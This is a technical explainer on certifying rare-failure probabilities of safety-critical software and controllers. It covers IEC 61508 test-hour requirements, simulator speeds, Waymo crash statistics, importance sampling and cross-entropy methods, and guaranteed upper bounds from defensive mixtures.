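An advisory annex to the international safety standard IEC 61508 (part 7, Annex D) includes a table of the failure-free operation needed for claims about existing software. Daniels and Tudor (2022) reproduce the table in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*. The standard has four safety integrity levels (SILs), of which SIL 4 is the strictest.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failure-free hours at 95% | Time with one copy |
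|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 340,000 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁸ | 34,000 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁷ | 3,400 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 340 years |

These numbers come from applying the rule of three to the strict end of each range. For systems that act on demand, SIL 4 corresponds to a failure probability between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴, and showing 10⁻⁵ takes 300,000 demands without a failure.

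Daniels and Tudor argue that such statistics mislead even when enough hours can be run. They imagine a program that can't handle 29 February. If it started on 1 March 2016, it would run for 35,040 hours without failure, through 28 February 2020, and fail the next day. Based on those hours, the rule of three would put its failure rate below about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per hour.

The error in this example comes from the sample, because four consecutive years of dates without a leap day are not a random selection. A simulator that picked each episode's date at random would simulate 29 February about once in 1,461 episodes.

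Another of their objections applies to parallel testing. A million copies that each run for one hour add up to a million hours, but they provide no evidence about the second hour. A thousand simulators can each run different episodes, but splitting a single episode between them could miss failures that build up slowly, as testing in 40-second slices can.

### What faster simulators change

Simulators have become much faster since 1993. *Learning to Drift with Individual Wheel Drive* (2025) describes a simplified car simulator that runs a million cars at once on a single consumer graphics card. In one second of real time, each car advances 30 steps of 0.01 seconds, so the card simulates a total of 300,000 seconds of driving.

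At that rate, 3.0 million one-minute episodes take ten minutes and 3.0 billion take a week. The three billion hours for SIL 4 would take 14 months on one card, or about four days on 100. Butler and Finelli's 10¹⁰ hours would take just under four years on one card. The published speed is for the vehicle model, so a large neural controller in each car could slow the test considerably.

Traffic makes simulation slower. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.3 million agent-steps per second on one server-grade graphics processor. An agent is a vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist, and a step is 0.1 seconds of simulated time. This speed includes running the neural network that drives the agents. It was measured during training, so a test without training might run faster.

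A one-minute episode has 600 steps, so the simulator completes about 2,200 agent-minutes per second. If each agent-minute counted as an episode, the 3.0 billion episodes needed for a target of 10⁻⁹ would take 16 days on one processor. But agent-minutes from the same scene aren't independent, because the agents react to each other and one bad junction can cause several collisions. If each scene has 50 agents and the tester counts only one of them, the same processor would need 2.2 years for 10⁻⁹ and 19 hours for 10⁻⁶.

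Adding hardware doesn't always reduce the running time proportionally. A machine with eight graphics processors reached 2.8 million agent-steps per second, only about twice the speed of a single processor.

Both simulators represent the world by quantities such as positions and speeds. A controller that works from camera images needs a simulator that renders images, and Wu, Rangesh and colleagues put the speed of such simulators at tens of frames per second. That is close to real time for a controller that acts ten times per second, so testing for a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ would still take years on 1,000 machines.

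Even when enough episodes can be run, the controller may not be good enough to pass. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) notes that Gigaflow, an earlier simulator that trains cars by having them drive among copies of themselves, produced a policy that went more than 3 million simulated kilometres between incidents. An incident is a collision or leaving the road. At an average of 30 km/h, that distance takes 100,000 hours. A test of 3.0 billion one-minute episodes would then produce about 500 incidents, but the zero-failure rule allows none.

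Butler and Finelli's conclusion therefore no longer holds for simulated tests of a controller whose surroundings take little compute to simulate. It still holds for physical tests, which run in real time. The FAA's example fleet of 1,000 airplanes flies 60 million hours over its life. If a failure condition never occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound would be 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is 50 times the limit for catastrophic conditions.

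Billions of simulated episodes can put an upper bound on the failure probability in the simulator, but applying that bound to the real machine requires separate evidence about the simulator's errors. Running more episodes on faster computers doesn't reduce those errors.

### How far real mileage goes

Road driving has far more physical evidence than most applications. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much driving it would take to show that automated cars are safe. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure rule, showing at 95% confidence that automated cars do no worse takes

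3.0 ÷ (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving before they put the cars into service.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has now almost reached that distance, mostly by carrying passengers. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, and compares its crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The approximate counts below are calculated from its published reductions in crashes.

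| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 |

The mileage is easily sufficient for all three categories. Even with only three serious crashes, the exact 95% upper bound is about 7.8, far below the 58 expected of human drivers. (This ignores uncertainty in the human figure, which comes from police reports and an adjustment for where Waymo drives.)

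Waymo publishes these numbers about its own cars, but an independent study also found a difference in the same direction. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covered about 50 million driverless miles and found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile than for human drivers.

Results for single cities are less certain. Waymo had no serious crashes in 8.6 million miles around Atlanta, which its table lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two over that distance, and at that rate there is a 15% chance of having none. In the IIHS study, Waymo's overall crash rate in Austin was 4% higher than human drivers', but the sample there was relatively small.

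Even the full 271 million miles are too few to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. At the 2016 rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths over that distance. If Waymo's cars had been involved in none, the 95% upper bound on their rate would be 1.1 per 100 million miles, about the same as the human average. A single death would raise the bound to 1.7. The serious crashes don't establish the death rate either, because the ratio of deaths to serious injuries may be different for driverless cars.

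Showing a lower death rate takes much longer. Suppose the true rate is half the human rate, and the company wants a 95% chance of proving at 95% confidence that its cars are safer. As with a controller at p = ε/2, N × ε must be about 31, which requires 2.8 billion miles. Waymo (2026) gave its total through March as more than 220 million miles, so the fleet added about 50 million in the following three months. At that pace it would need roughly another 13 years, though a growing fleet would need less time.

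The software is also unlikely to stay the same for that long. Daniels and Tudor want the count to restart after any change, unless the developer can show that the earlier evidence still applies. This rule, applied strictly, would discard most of the mileage of a fleet with regular updates. Without it, the crash rate is an average over many versions, and the newest version may be better or worse than that average.

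According to Quartz (2026), analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The record is strong evidence about those roads, but applying it to other roads requires further assumptions.

Aviation's target of 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour is much harder to demonstrate. At an average of 20 miles per hour, 271 million miles is about 14 million hours. Without a single catastrophic failure, that would support an upper limit of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, roughly 200 times the target.

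## Importance sampling: making failures common and correcting for it

When neither the real machine nor a fast simulator can supply enough episodes, the tester can use importance sampling. The tester makes failures far more common in the simulator than in operation, for example by simulating stronger gusts, noisier sensors or more pilots who turn the wrong way, and then corrects the estimated failure probability for these changes. Depending on the changes chosen, this method can cut the number of episodes needed by a factor of several hundred thousand or do worse than plain counting.

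### The estimator

Let x stand for everything random in an episode, meaning the starting state and all the disturbances. The nominal distribution gives x a density f(x). The tester draws episodes from a different **proposal distribution**, with density g(x), and records an **importance weight** for each:

w(x) = f(x) ÷ g(x).

An episode that is ten times as likely under the proposal as in operation gets a weight of 0.1. The estimate of the failure probability p is the average

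p̂ = (1/N) Σ F(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), summed over the N episodes,

where F is the failure indicator. Safe episodes add nothing, and each failure adds its weight. If g equals f, every weight is 1 and the formula is a plain count.

The correction is exact on average, because the proposal density cancels:

E[F(x) w(x)] = ∫ F(x) (f(x) ÷ g(x)) g(x) dx = ∫ F(x) f(x) dx = p.

This works only if g is above zero wherever a failure can happen in operation. If the proposal never produces some kind of failure, the estimate leaves that kind out and is too low on average.

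Many proposals satisfy the condition, and they differ in how much p̂ varies from one test to the next. The usual measure is the **relative error**, which is the standard deviation of p̂ divided by p. Let M be the average of F(x)w(x)² over draws from the proposal. To reach a relative error of r, the tester needs

N = (M ÷ p² − 1) ÷ r².

In plain sampling, M equals p, so N is about 1/(p r²). Achieving a relative error of 10% therefore requires enough episodes to produce about 100 failures.

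The best possible proposal makes N as small as it can be. It is the failure distribution itself, which keeps the nominal density for failures and gives safe episodes none:

g*(x) = F(x) f(x) ÷ p.

Every draw from g* is a failure with a weight of exactly p, so a single episode is enough to estimate p exactly. But writing down g* requires knowing p and which episodes fail, which the test is supposed to find out. All practical methods therefore search for a proposal that resembles g* and is easy to draw from.

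### A failure at five standard deviations

Suppose an episode has a single disturbance X with a standard normal distribution, and the system fails when X exceeds 5. The failure probability is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, so plain sampling needs about 350 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

Now let the tester draw X from a normal distribution with a mean of 5 and the same spread. Half the draws fail. The weight of a draw at x is e^(12.5 − 5x), which is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ at x = 5 and 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ at x = 6. Writing Q(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t, the average M works out as e²⁵ × Q(10), and

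M ÷ p² − 1 = e²⁵ × Q(10) ÷ Q(5)² − 1 ≈ 5.68.

Dividing by 0.1² gives 568 runs, about 600,000 times fewer than plain sampling.

With a general mean m, M is e^(m²) × Q(5 + m), which shows what happens if the tester picks a different mean:

| Mean of the proposal | Share of draws that fail | Runs for 10% relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 0.00003% | 350 million |
| 3 | 2% | 6,000 |
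| 5 | 50% | 568 |
| 7 | 98% | 4,000 |
| 10 | over 99.9999% | 120 million |

When the proposal has a mean of 10, practically every run fails, but the tester still needs 120 million runs. Most of these failures would almost never occur in operation, and the runs rarely include the failures just above 5 that make up most of p. A good proposal has to produce the failures that are most likely in operation.

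The same distinction appears in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026), which tests a commercial truck planner. In 2,000 plain simulations of another vehicle cutting in, the truck never collided. A reinforcement-learning method that adds errors to the truck's perception caused collisions in 95% of 300 runs. A method based on a diffusion model, a kind of generative network, caused collisions in only 3%, but its errors were far more plausible, with an average log-density of about −1,490, against −2,870 for the reinforcement-learning method. The diffusion method therefore looks much more promising for estimating p, although Warner and colleagues were looking for failures to diagnose and report no failure probability.

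In the one-dimensional case, importance sampling needs very few extra runs when failures are rarer. Raising the limit from 5 to 6 lowers p to about 10⁻⁹, and plain sampling then needs 100 billion runs, while a proposal with its mean at 6 needs 687. In *Beyond exponential tilting*, Li, Reimann and colleagues (2026) prove a general version of this result for normally distributed inputs. When the tester moves the mean to the likeliest failure, the relative error still grows as the noise shrinks, but slowly, doubling when the noise variance is cut by a factor of 16. They also propose samplers that account for the curvature of the boundary between safe and failing inputs, which keep the relative error from growing or even reduce it as the noise shrinks.

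These results depend on gradients of the simulated outcome, a smooth boundary and one failure point that dominates all others. A simulator containing an airliner's avoidance logic may provide none of these. The 568 runs also give an estimate with a typical error of 10%, not an upper bound with a stated confidence. Work such as *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) tries to provide such a bound, which must account for failures the proposal missed.

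### Why whole episodes are harder

An episode contains a disturbance at every step, so its weight is a product:

w = (f₁ ÷ g₁) × (f₂ ÷ g₂) × … × (f_T ÷ g_T),

with one ratio for each of T steps. Small mismatches multiply.

Suppose a tester raises the share of wrong pilot responses in VerticalCAS from 20% to 50% for all 40 seconds. Each wrong response then multiplies the weight by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4, and each right one multiplies it by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6. The average squared factor is ½ × (0.4² + 1.6²) = 1.36. If the pilot's response in a given second doesn't affect whether the aircraft come too close, raising the error rate in that second causes no extra failures but still multiplies M by 1.36. If only the last ten seconds matter, raising it in the other 30 multiplies the number of episodes needed by about 1.36³⁰, or 10,000.

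A longer episode alone does not increase the number of runs needed. Suppose a system fails when the sum of 40 independent normal disturbances is more than five standard deviations above its mean. Shifting the mean of each disturbance by 5/√40, or about 0.8, of its own standard deviation shifts the mean of the sum by five of the sum's standard deviations, and the tester needs 568 runs, as before. Li and colleagues' first example has 4,000 random inputs, and their method still works because it calculates the right direction in which to shift them.

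The difficulty comes from changes in wrong directions, which are hard to avoid when the proposal has to be learned from samples. The F-16 fighter in the study by Delecki and colleagues has six disturbances at each of 200 steps, or 1,200 in total. If the means of 1,200 irrelevant disturbances are each off by a tenth of a standard deviation, M grows by a factor of e¹², about 160,000. That would raise the number of runs from 568 in the one-dimensional case to about 110 million, eliminating nearly all the advantage over plain sampling.

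### The cross-entropy method

The standard way to learn a proposal is the cross-entropy method. The tester picks a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with adjustable means and spreads, and looks for the member with the lowest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the failure distribution g*. This divergence measures how poorly one distribution approximates another. To minimise it, the tester chooses the parameters that make the observed failures as likely as possible, with each failure counted according to its weight.

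At the start there are no failures to fit. The method gets around this by using the failure score and approaching the real limit in stages:

1. Begin with the nominal distribution as the proposal.
2. Simulate a batch of episodes from the current proposal and compute their failure scores.
3. Set a temporary limit that a fixed share of the batch exceeds, for example the worst 20%.
4. Fit the proposal's parameters to those episodes, using their importance weights.
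5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the temporary limit reaches the real one.
6. Draw a final batch from the finished proposal and average the weights of its failures.

In the one-dimensional example, with very large batches and a fixed spread, the method would go through these rounds:

| Round | Temporary limit | New mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 1.40 |
| 2 | 2.24 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 3.43 | 3.69 |
| 4 | 4.53 | 4.73 |
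| 5 | 5 (the real limit) | 5.19 |

The final mean is the average of X among real failures, and it works as well as a mean of exactly 5. With 10,000 draws per round, the search takes 50,000 runs. This is far more than the estimate itself needs, but plain sampling would take 7,000 times as many runs as the search.

Letting the method adjust the proposal's spread as well as its mean can ruin the estimate. *Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (Lorek, Nowak and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where failure means exceeding 4. If only the mean is free, the best-fit mean is 4.23 and the estimate is stable. If the variance v is also free, its best fit is 0.047, because failures cluster just above 4, and the variance of the estimate is then infinite. This happens because M contains the integral of f²/g, where f² shrinks like e^(−x²) and 1/g grows like e^(x²/2v),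 so the integral is finite only if v is above ½.

A tester would have trouble noticing this. Under the narrow proposal, a draw near 4.2 has a weight of about 0.00003 and a draw at 5.5 has a weight of about 2, but a draw that high occurs only about once in 560 million. Until one occurs, repeated estimates agree closely with each other.

Lorek and colleagues therefore force the proposal to keep more than half the nominal variance in every direction, which they prove is enough for a finite variance when the inputs are normal. They compared their search with and without this limit on seven test problems, with 20 runs each. Zero or no finite number was the result in 99 of the 140 runs without the limit and in none of the runs with it. They stress that a finite variance can still be too large to be useful.

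The method can be very efficient. On a problem with two random inputs and a failure probability of 4.8 × 10⁻⁶, 100,000 samples gave a relative error of 0.7%, compared with about 140% for the same number of plain samples. On another problem, with random changes to the weights of an image-recognition network, the relative error was also 0.7%, but the estimates differed by about 5% from a reference value based on 50 million plain samples. The reference has an error of only about 2%, so the estimates may well have missed a small part of the failures.

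Other recent methods are also designed to keep proposals from becoming too narrow. Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, mix in a heavy-tailed distribution and reduce its share as the search proceeds. They also replace the hard temporary limit with a smooth curve, so that every episode in a batch contributes to the fit. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) uses neural networks to shape several proposals, pushes them apart so that they don't all cover the same failures, and keeps one broad distribution for regions the others miss. In *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (Helal and Elvira, 2025), several proposals adapt through a chain of levels borrowed from splitting. That paper's tests concern structural reliability, and the results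 may not carry over to a controller that reacts to its own mistakes.

*Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (Kruse, Schlichting and Kochenderfer, 2025) reports much worse results on a control problem, an F-16 in a dive with drifting sensors, 202 random inputs and a failure probability of 6.1 × 10⁻⁴. The usual proposal, a mixture of normal distributions, gave estimates 99.9% too low. Each of the mixture's eight components has about 20,000 numbers describing how the inputs vary together, and each round fits all eight components to about 2,000 episodes. The final mixture produced only stalls and no crashes into the ground.

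Kruse and colleagues propose a simpler mixture that needs only about 1,600 such numbers per component. On an oscillator with 200 inputs, its estimates came within 3% of the failure probability on average. On the F-16, they were 49% too low on average, with a spread of 62 percentage points, after about 69,000 simulations. Plain sampling would have been more accurate with that many runs, producing about 42 failures and a relative error of 15%.

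### Proposals that depend on the state

The cross-entropy versions above choose disturbances regardless of the state of the episode. But the pilot's wrong response matters most when the intruder is close and the aircraft are converging. A proposal that depends on the state can leave the disturbance distribution unchanged until then, which avoids multiplying the weight by unnecessary factors.

Delecki and colleagues built such a proposal from two small neural networks. At each step, the networks take the current state and return the mean and spread of a normal distribution, from which the simulator draws the next disturbance. The starting state, the controller and the physics keep their nominal probabilities, so these cancel from the weight, leaving only the ratio of the nominal to the proposed disturbance density at each step. The tester therefore doesn't need to know how the controller works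 internally.

Their algorithm, called SPAIS, works as follows:

1. Train the proposal networks to reproduce the nominal disturbances, so that the search starts from ordinary operation.
2. Simulate a set of episodes with the proposal, and store each one's failure score and importance weight.
3. Simulate a new set, store those results too, and pair each new episode with one from the current set.
4. Compute a merit for both, equal to the importance weight times a number between 0 and 1 that rises steeply near the failure limit. Replace the old episode with the new one with probability min(1, new merit ÷ old merit).
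5. Adjust the networks so that the disturbances in the surviving episodes become more likely.
6. Repeat from step 3 for a fixed number of rounds, then average the weights of all the failures stored along the way.

The replacement rule in step 4 is a Metropolis–Hastings step, a standard way of drawing from a distribution whose density is known only up to a constant factor. If the networks stayed fixed, repeating this step would gradually turn the surviving set into a sample of likely failures and near failures. The search needs the smooth curve because a strict rule would give all safe episodes a merit of zero, and nearly every episode is safe early in the search.

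The 50,000 episodes in each trial include those used to train the networks. The table gives the average absolute difference between the estimate and the reference value, as a fraction of the reference value.

| System | Controller | p | Plain sampling | Cross-entropy | SPAIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Rules | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.06 |
| Car at a crosswalk | Driving equation | 5.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
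| Aircraft collision avoidance | Lookup table | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.54 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | Scripted recovery | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.74 | 1.13 | 0.09 |

On the F-16, SPAIS cut the average error from 0.74 to 0.09. The 0.74 was partly bad luck, since plain sampling should produce 3.3 failures per trial on average, which gives an average error of about 0.44. To reach 0.09, plain sampling would need roughly 1.2 million episodes, about 24 times as many as SPAIS used. The same calculation gives factors of about 18 for the aircraft and 27 for the car. These reductions are worthwhile, but far smaller than the factor of 600,000 in the one-dimensional case.

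None of the four controllers is a neural network. The car follows the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets its acceleration from its speed and the gap ahead. The F-16 levels its wings and then pulls up. The aircraft problem comes from the *AVOIDDS* simulator (Smyers, Katz and colleagues, 2023), built to test neural networks that spot other aircraft in camera images. Its avoidance logic is VerticalCAS in the original table form. Delecki and colleagues removed the neural part by replacing the camera and its network with perfect knowledge of the intruder's position. SPAIS could be run on a neural controller without changes, but a network may fail in scattered pockets of states that are harder for SPAIS to learn than a late pull-up. These results don't test how well it would handle such failures.

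### Tests on neural controllers

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) studied two neural controllers trained by reinforcement learning, one driving a simulated car and one moving a simulated humanoid. A well-trained agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples of failure to learn from. So they used weaker versions of the same agent, which fail often, to train a second network to predict from the starting conditions whether an episode would end in failure. The tester then samples more of the starting conditions predicted to be risky and corrects for this with importance weights.

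In this setting the tester controls only part of the randomness, and the same start can end safely or not. Let h(x) be the probability of failure from start x. M is then the integral of f²h/g, and the proposal that minimises it is

g(x) ∝ f(x) √h(x).

If one start is 100 times as likely to fail as another, the tester should oversample it by a factor of only ten. When h is always 0 or 1, the square root changes nothing, so the formula again gives the ideal proposal g*.

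For the car, the method needed 750 runs to match the accuracy that plain sampling reached with 11,000. For the humanoid, it needed 15,000 runs instead of 510,000. These reductions, by factors of about 15 and 34, are similar to those SPAIS later achieved on different systems.

The approach depends on the weaker agents failing in the same places as the final one. *Rare event failure test case generation in Learning-Enabled-Controllers* (Vardhan and Sztipanovits, 2022) tests it on a neural network that brakes a car. In the harder of two scenarios, random search took about 22,000 episodes on average to find a failure, and the predictor took 36. But the predictor's quality varied widely between training runs. Reinforcement learning doesn't improve an agent steadily, and failures from an earlier stage can be a poor guide to the ones that remain. The paper measures only how quickly the search found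 failures, so the reduction in trials needed to estimate p could be much smaller.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses importance weights to measure how much retraining improved its controllers. One controller is a neural network with 190,000 parameters that walks a simulated four-legged robot over terrain chosen mostly for its predicted risk. After retraining, its estimated failure rate fell from 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.

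He and colleagues also tried the method on a physical robot arm that picks up a banana, where every run takes real time. Over 50 weighted trials, the estimated failure rate fell from 11.2% to 3.7%. The effective sample size, (Σw)² ÷ Σw², was only 12.4, so the weights were uneven enough that the 50 trials gave about as much information as 12 ordinary ones. At those rates, 12 ordinary trials would average about one failure and half a failure, respectively. They acknowledge that the estimates are imprecise.

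### How rare the tested failures are

Researchers normally check an importance-sampling estimate against a reference value from plain sampling, which limits how rare the failures in a benchmark can be. Delecki and colleagues used 10 million plain runs per system, and Uesato and colleagues used 5 million for the car and 20 million for the humanoid. Even these references are imprecise. For the pendulum, 10 million runs produce about 200 failures, which gives the reference a relative error of about 7%. That is larger than the 6% average error measured for SPAIS against that reference.

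At p = 10⁻⁹, ten million runs have a 1% chance of producing even one failure. A reference estimate with a relative error of 10% would take 100 billion runs. The evidence that these methods work on control systems therefore comes from failure probabilities thousands of times higher than aviation's strictest target, and a proposal that finds all the important failures at 10⁻⁵ may not do so at 10⁻⁹. Li and colleagues report estimates as low as 5 × 10⁻²⁰³, but for a system of two equations whose most likely failure they can calculate directly.

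Fast simulators could narrow this gap. At the speed of the simplified car simulator that runs a million cars at once, 100 billion one-minute episodes would take about eight months on one graphics card, or just over two days on 100 cards. Those episodes would show whether importance sampling estimates are still right at 10⁻⁹, though nobody would need importance sampling for a system that fast to simulate.

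## Turning an importance-sampling estimate into a guaranteed upper bound

An importance-sampling estimate of p can be too low, so a certificate needs an upper bound. Adding a margin for random error, calculated from the spread of the weighted failures in the sample, doesn't guarantee such a bound, because the margin can be tiny even when the estimate is badly wrong.

### A failure region that nobody sampled

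Suppose the earlier system with a single standard normal disturbance X now fails if X is above 5 or below −4.5. The upper region has a probability of 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ and the lower one 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, so p is about 3.7 × 10⁻⁶. The tester has found only the upper region and draws 10,000 values from a normal distribution with a mean of 5.

About half of these draws fail, and all the failures are above 5. The estimate is about 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, with a relative error of 2.4% as estimated from the sample. The textbook 95% upper limit, 1.645 standard errors above the estimate, is 3.0 × 10⁻⁷, but the true p is 12 times that limit.

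The estimator is still correct on average, but only because of draws that will never happen in practice. This proposal gives a value below −4.5 about once in 10²¹ draws, and such a draw would get a weight above 10¹⁵. With these draws included, the standard deviation of the estimate is about 600 million times p. The tester's sample contains none of them, and running more episodes with the same proposal only narrows the interval around the wrong value.

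*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2021) proves that this happens in general when a proposal covers only one of two such regions. As both regions become rarer, the estimate settles on the probability of the covered region, and the error calculated from the sample stays modest. *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* (Choi and Glynn, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion for a wider class of problems. With a poor proposal and too few runs, the tester in effect estimates the probability of a smaller event inside the real one.

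In a two-dimensional test by Arief and colleagues, a cross-entropy search with a single normal distribution found only one of two failure regions. Its estimates were about 50% too low, though its reported error was mostly below 5%. A mixture of two normal distributions worked well, but choosing two requires knowing how many failure regions there are. A larger mixture isn't always enough. In *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested mixtures of 25, 50 and 75 normal distributions on a five-dimensional problem where failures lie in every direction from the centre and p ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻⁸. All three mixtures gave estimates that were too low, again with small reported errors.

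### Why the usual checks pass

A common rule is to keep sampling until the estimated variance falls below some tolerance. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (Chatterjee and Diaconis, 2015) shows that this rule is flawed in principle. For any tolerance, there is a number of runs, the same for every problem, by which the rule will probably have stopped. Some problems need more runs than that, so the rule must stop too early on some of them, and a small estimated variance, though necessary for an accurate estimate, isn't sufficient. The number is about 2 × 10³⁰³ for a tolerance of 0.1, so the theorem doesn't predict when the rule will fail in practice.

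Another popular check is the effective sample size, which is low when a few weights dominate. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, point out that this measure ignores both where the samples lie and which quantity the tester wants to estimate. The measure also can't fall below 1, even when the estimator's variance is infinite.

In the example with two regions, the check can give either false reassurance or a false alarm. If the tester applies it only to the draws that failed, the effective sample size is about 1,500, which seems adequate even though the estimate is 13 times too low. If the tester includes the safe draws, the effective sample size usually drops below five, because a few draws far below 5 have very large weights. It would be just as low if the system failed only above 5, even though the same proposal would then be excellent.

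Chatterjee and Diaconis suggest checking the largest weight's share of the total instead, but they give a case where this fails. Suppose a sampler draws from N points with equal probability, while the nominal distribution puts about half its probability on one point and spreads the rest evenly over the others. Until the sampler hits that point, every weight is exactly ½, so no weight stands out, but the estimate of the total probability is ½ when it should be 1.

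Choi and Glynn, as well as Chatterjee and Diaconis, show that under certain conditions an accurate estimate takes roughly e^D runs, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the failure distribution and the proposal. But calculating D requires knowing where all the failures are. The practical checks use only the draws already made, so failures in a region with no draws can't affect them.

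### Capping the weights

The missed region did so much damage because its weights had no useful limit. A defensive mixture fixes that by drawing some of the episodes from the nominal distribution. With a share α from a distribution s aimed at suspected failures, and the rest from the nominal distribution f, the proposal is

g(x) = α s(x) + (1 − α) f(x).

Since g is never smaller than (1 − α) f, no weight can exceed

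W = 1 ÷ (1 − α).

With α = 0.5, the largest possible weight is 2, even for a failure in a region that nobody suspected.

Elizabeth Dietrich and three colleagues use this cap to derive a guaranteed bound in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*. Each episode's contribution to the estimate, F × w, now lies between 0 and W, so dividing the contributions by W makes the empirical Bernstein bound apply. After multiplying by W again, the upper bound is

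U = p̂ + √(2V ln(2/δ) ÷ N) + 7W ln(2/δ) ÷ (3(N − 1)),

where p̂ is the average of the N values and V is their sample variance. (The formula displayed in the theorem wrongly extends the square root over the last term. The one above comes from the end of the proof.)

Suppose the tester repeats the 10,000 draws with α = 0.5. About 5,000 come from the nominal distribution, and the chance that any of them falls below −4.5 is 1.7%. The tester will almost certainly miss the lower region again and get an estimate near 2.9 × 10⁻⁷, but the guaranteed bound is 1.7 × 10⁻³. The bound is correct this time, though about 470 times higher than p.

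Nearly all of that bound comes from the last term, which doesn't depend on what the tester observes. At δ = 0.05 and α = 0.5, it is about 17/N. To certify a failure probability of 10⁻⁶, the tester therefore needs at least 17 million runs, however good the proposal is. More aggressive mixtures need even more:

| Share aimed at failures (α) | Largest weight (W) | Minimum runs for ε = 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
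| 0 | 1 | 8.6 million |
| 0.15 | 1.18 | 10.1 million |
| 0.5 | 2 | 17.2 million |
| 0.9 | 10 | 86 million |

A plain test with no failures needs only 3.0 million runs to certify 10⁻⁶. Six million runs from a half-and-half mixture include 3.0 million nominal ones, so if none of those fails, the tester would do better to ignore the targeted runs and apply the zero-failure rule to the nominal ones.

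### Where the weighted bound helps

The bound is useful when p is well above 1/N, so that a plain test would produce many failures. Both experiments by Dietrich and colleagues meet this condition. Each experiment starts with a set of starting states that a simplified model predicts to be safe, then uses a more realistic simulation to find out how often that prediction is wrong.

In the first experiment, a car with adaptive cruise control must avoid hitting a braking car in front. Cars can brake at 8 metres per second squared in the simplified model but only at 3 in the simulation. Dietrich and colleagues fit a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the outcomes of untested cases and how uncertain each prediction is. They mostly test uncertain cases near the predicted boundary between starting states that are safe and those that lead to a crash. They then draw a polytope around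 the predicted failures and sample uniformly inside it. The true failure probability, estimated from 100 million plain runs, is about 0.00845.

Their weighted bound approached this value roughly in proportion to 1/N, while the exact binomial bound from plain sampling approached it in proportion to 1/√N. An idealised calculation shows why. Suppose that the polytope matches the failure region exactly, with α = 0.5 and δ = 0.05. The two bounds then typically exceed the true p by these amounts:

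| Runs | Weighted bound | Plain binomial bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.0019 | 0.0017 |
| 100,000 | 0.00024 | 0.00049 |
| 1 million | 0.00004 | 0.00015 |

The weighted bound becomes tighter than the plain one after about 15,000 runs, when a plain test would have produced roughly 125 failures. Its 1/N rate comes from the last term of the formula, which starts out large and shrinks quickly. After about 600,000 runs the square-root term is larger, and the weighted bound also improves only in proportion to 1/√N. The variance V can't reach zero while some runs are drawn from the nominal distribution, because most of those runs are safe and contribute nothing to the estimate.

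The second experiment is a quadrotor with 12 state variables. It must rise above 0.92 metres within the first second and stay there, without exceeding 1.5 metres, until five seconds have passed. With a million runs, α = 0.15 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the weighted bound is 0.0138 and the plain bound is 0.0143, compared with a true value of about 0.0137. A plain test would need tens of millions of runs to get as close to the true value as the weighted bound does. The learned failure region missed some real failures, but the bound still held because the nominal part of the mixture covers them.

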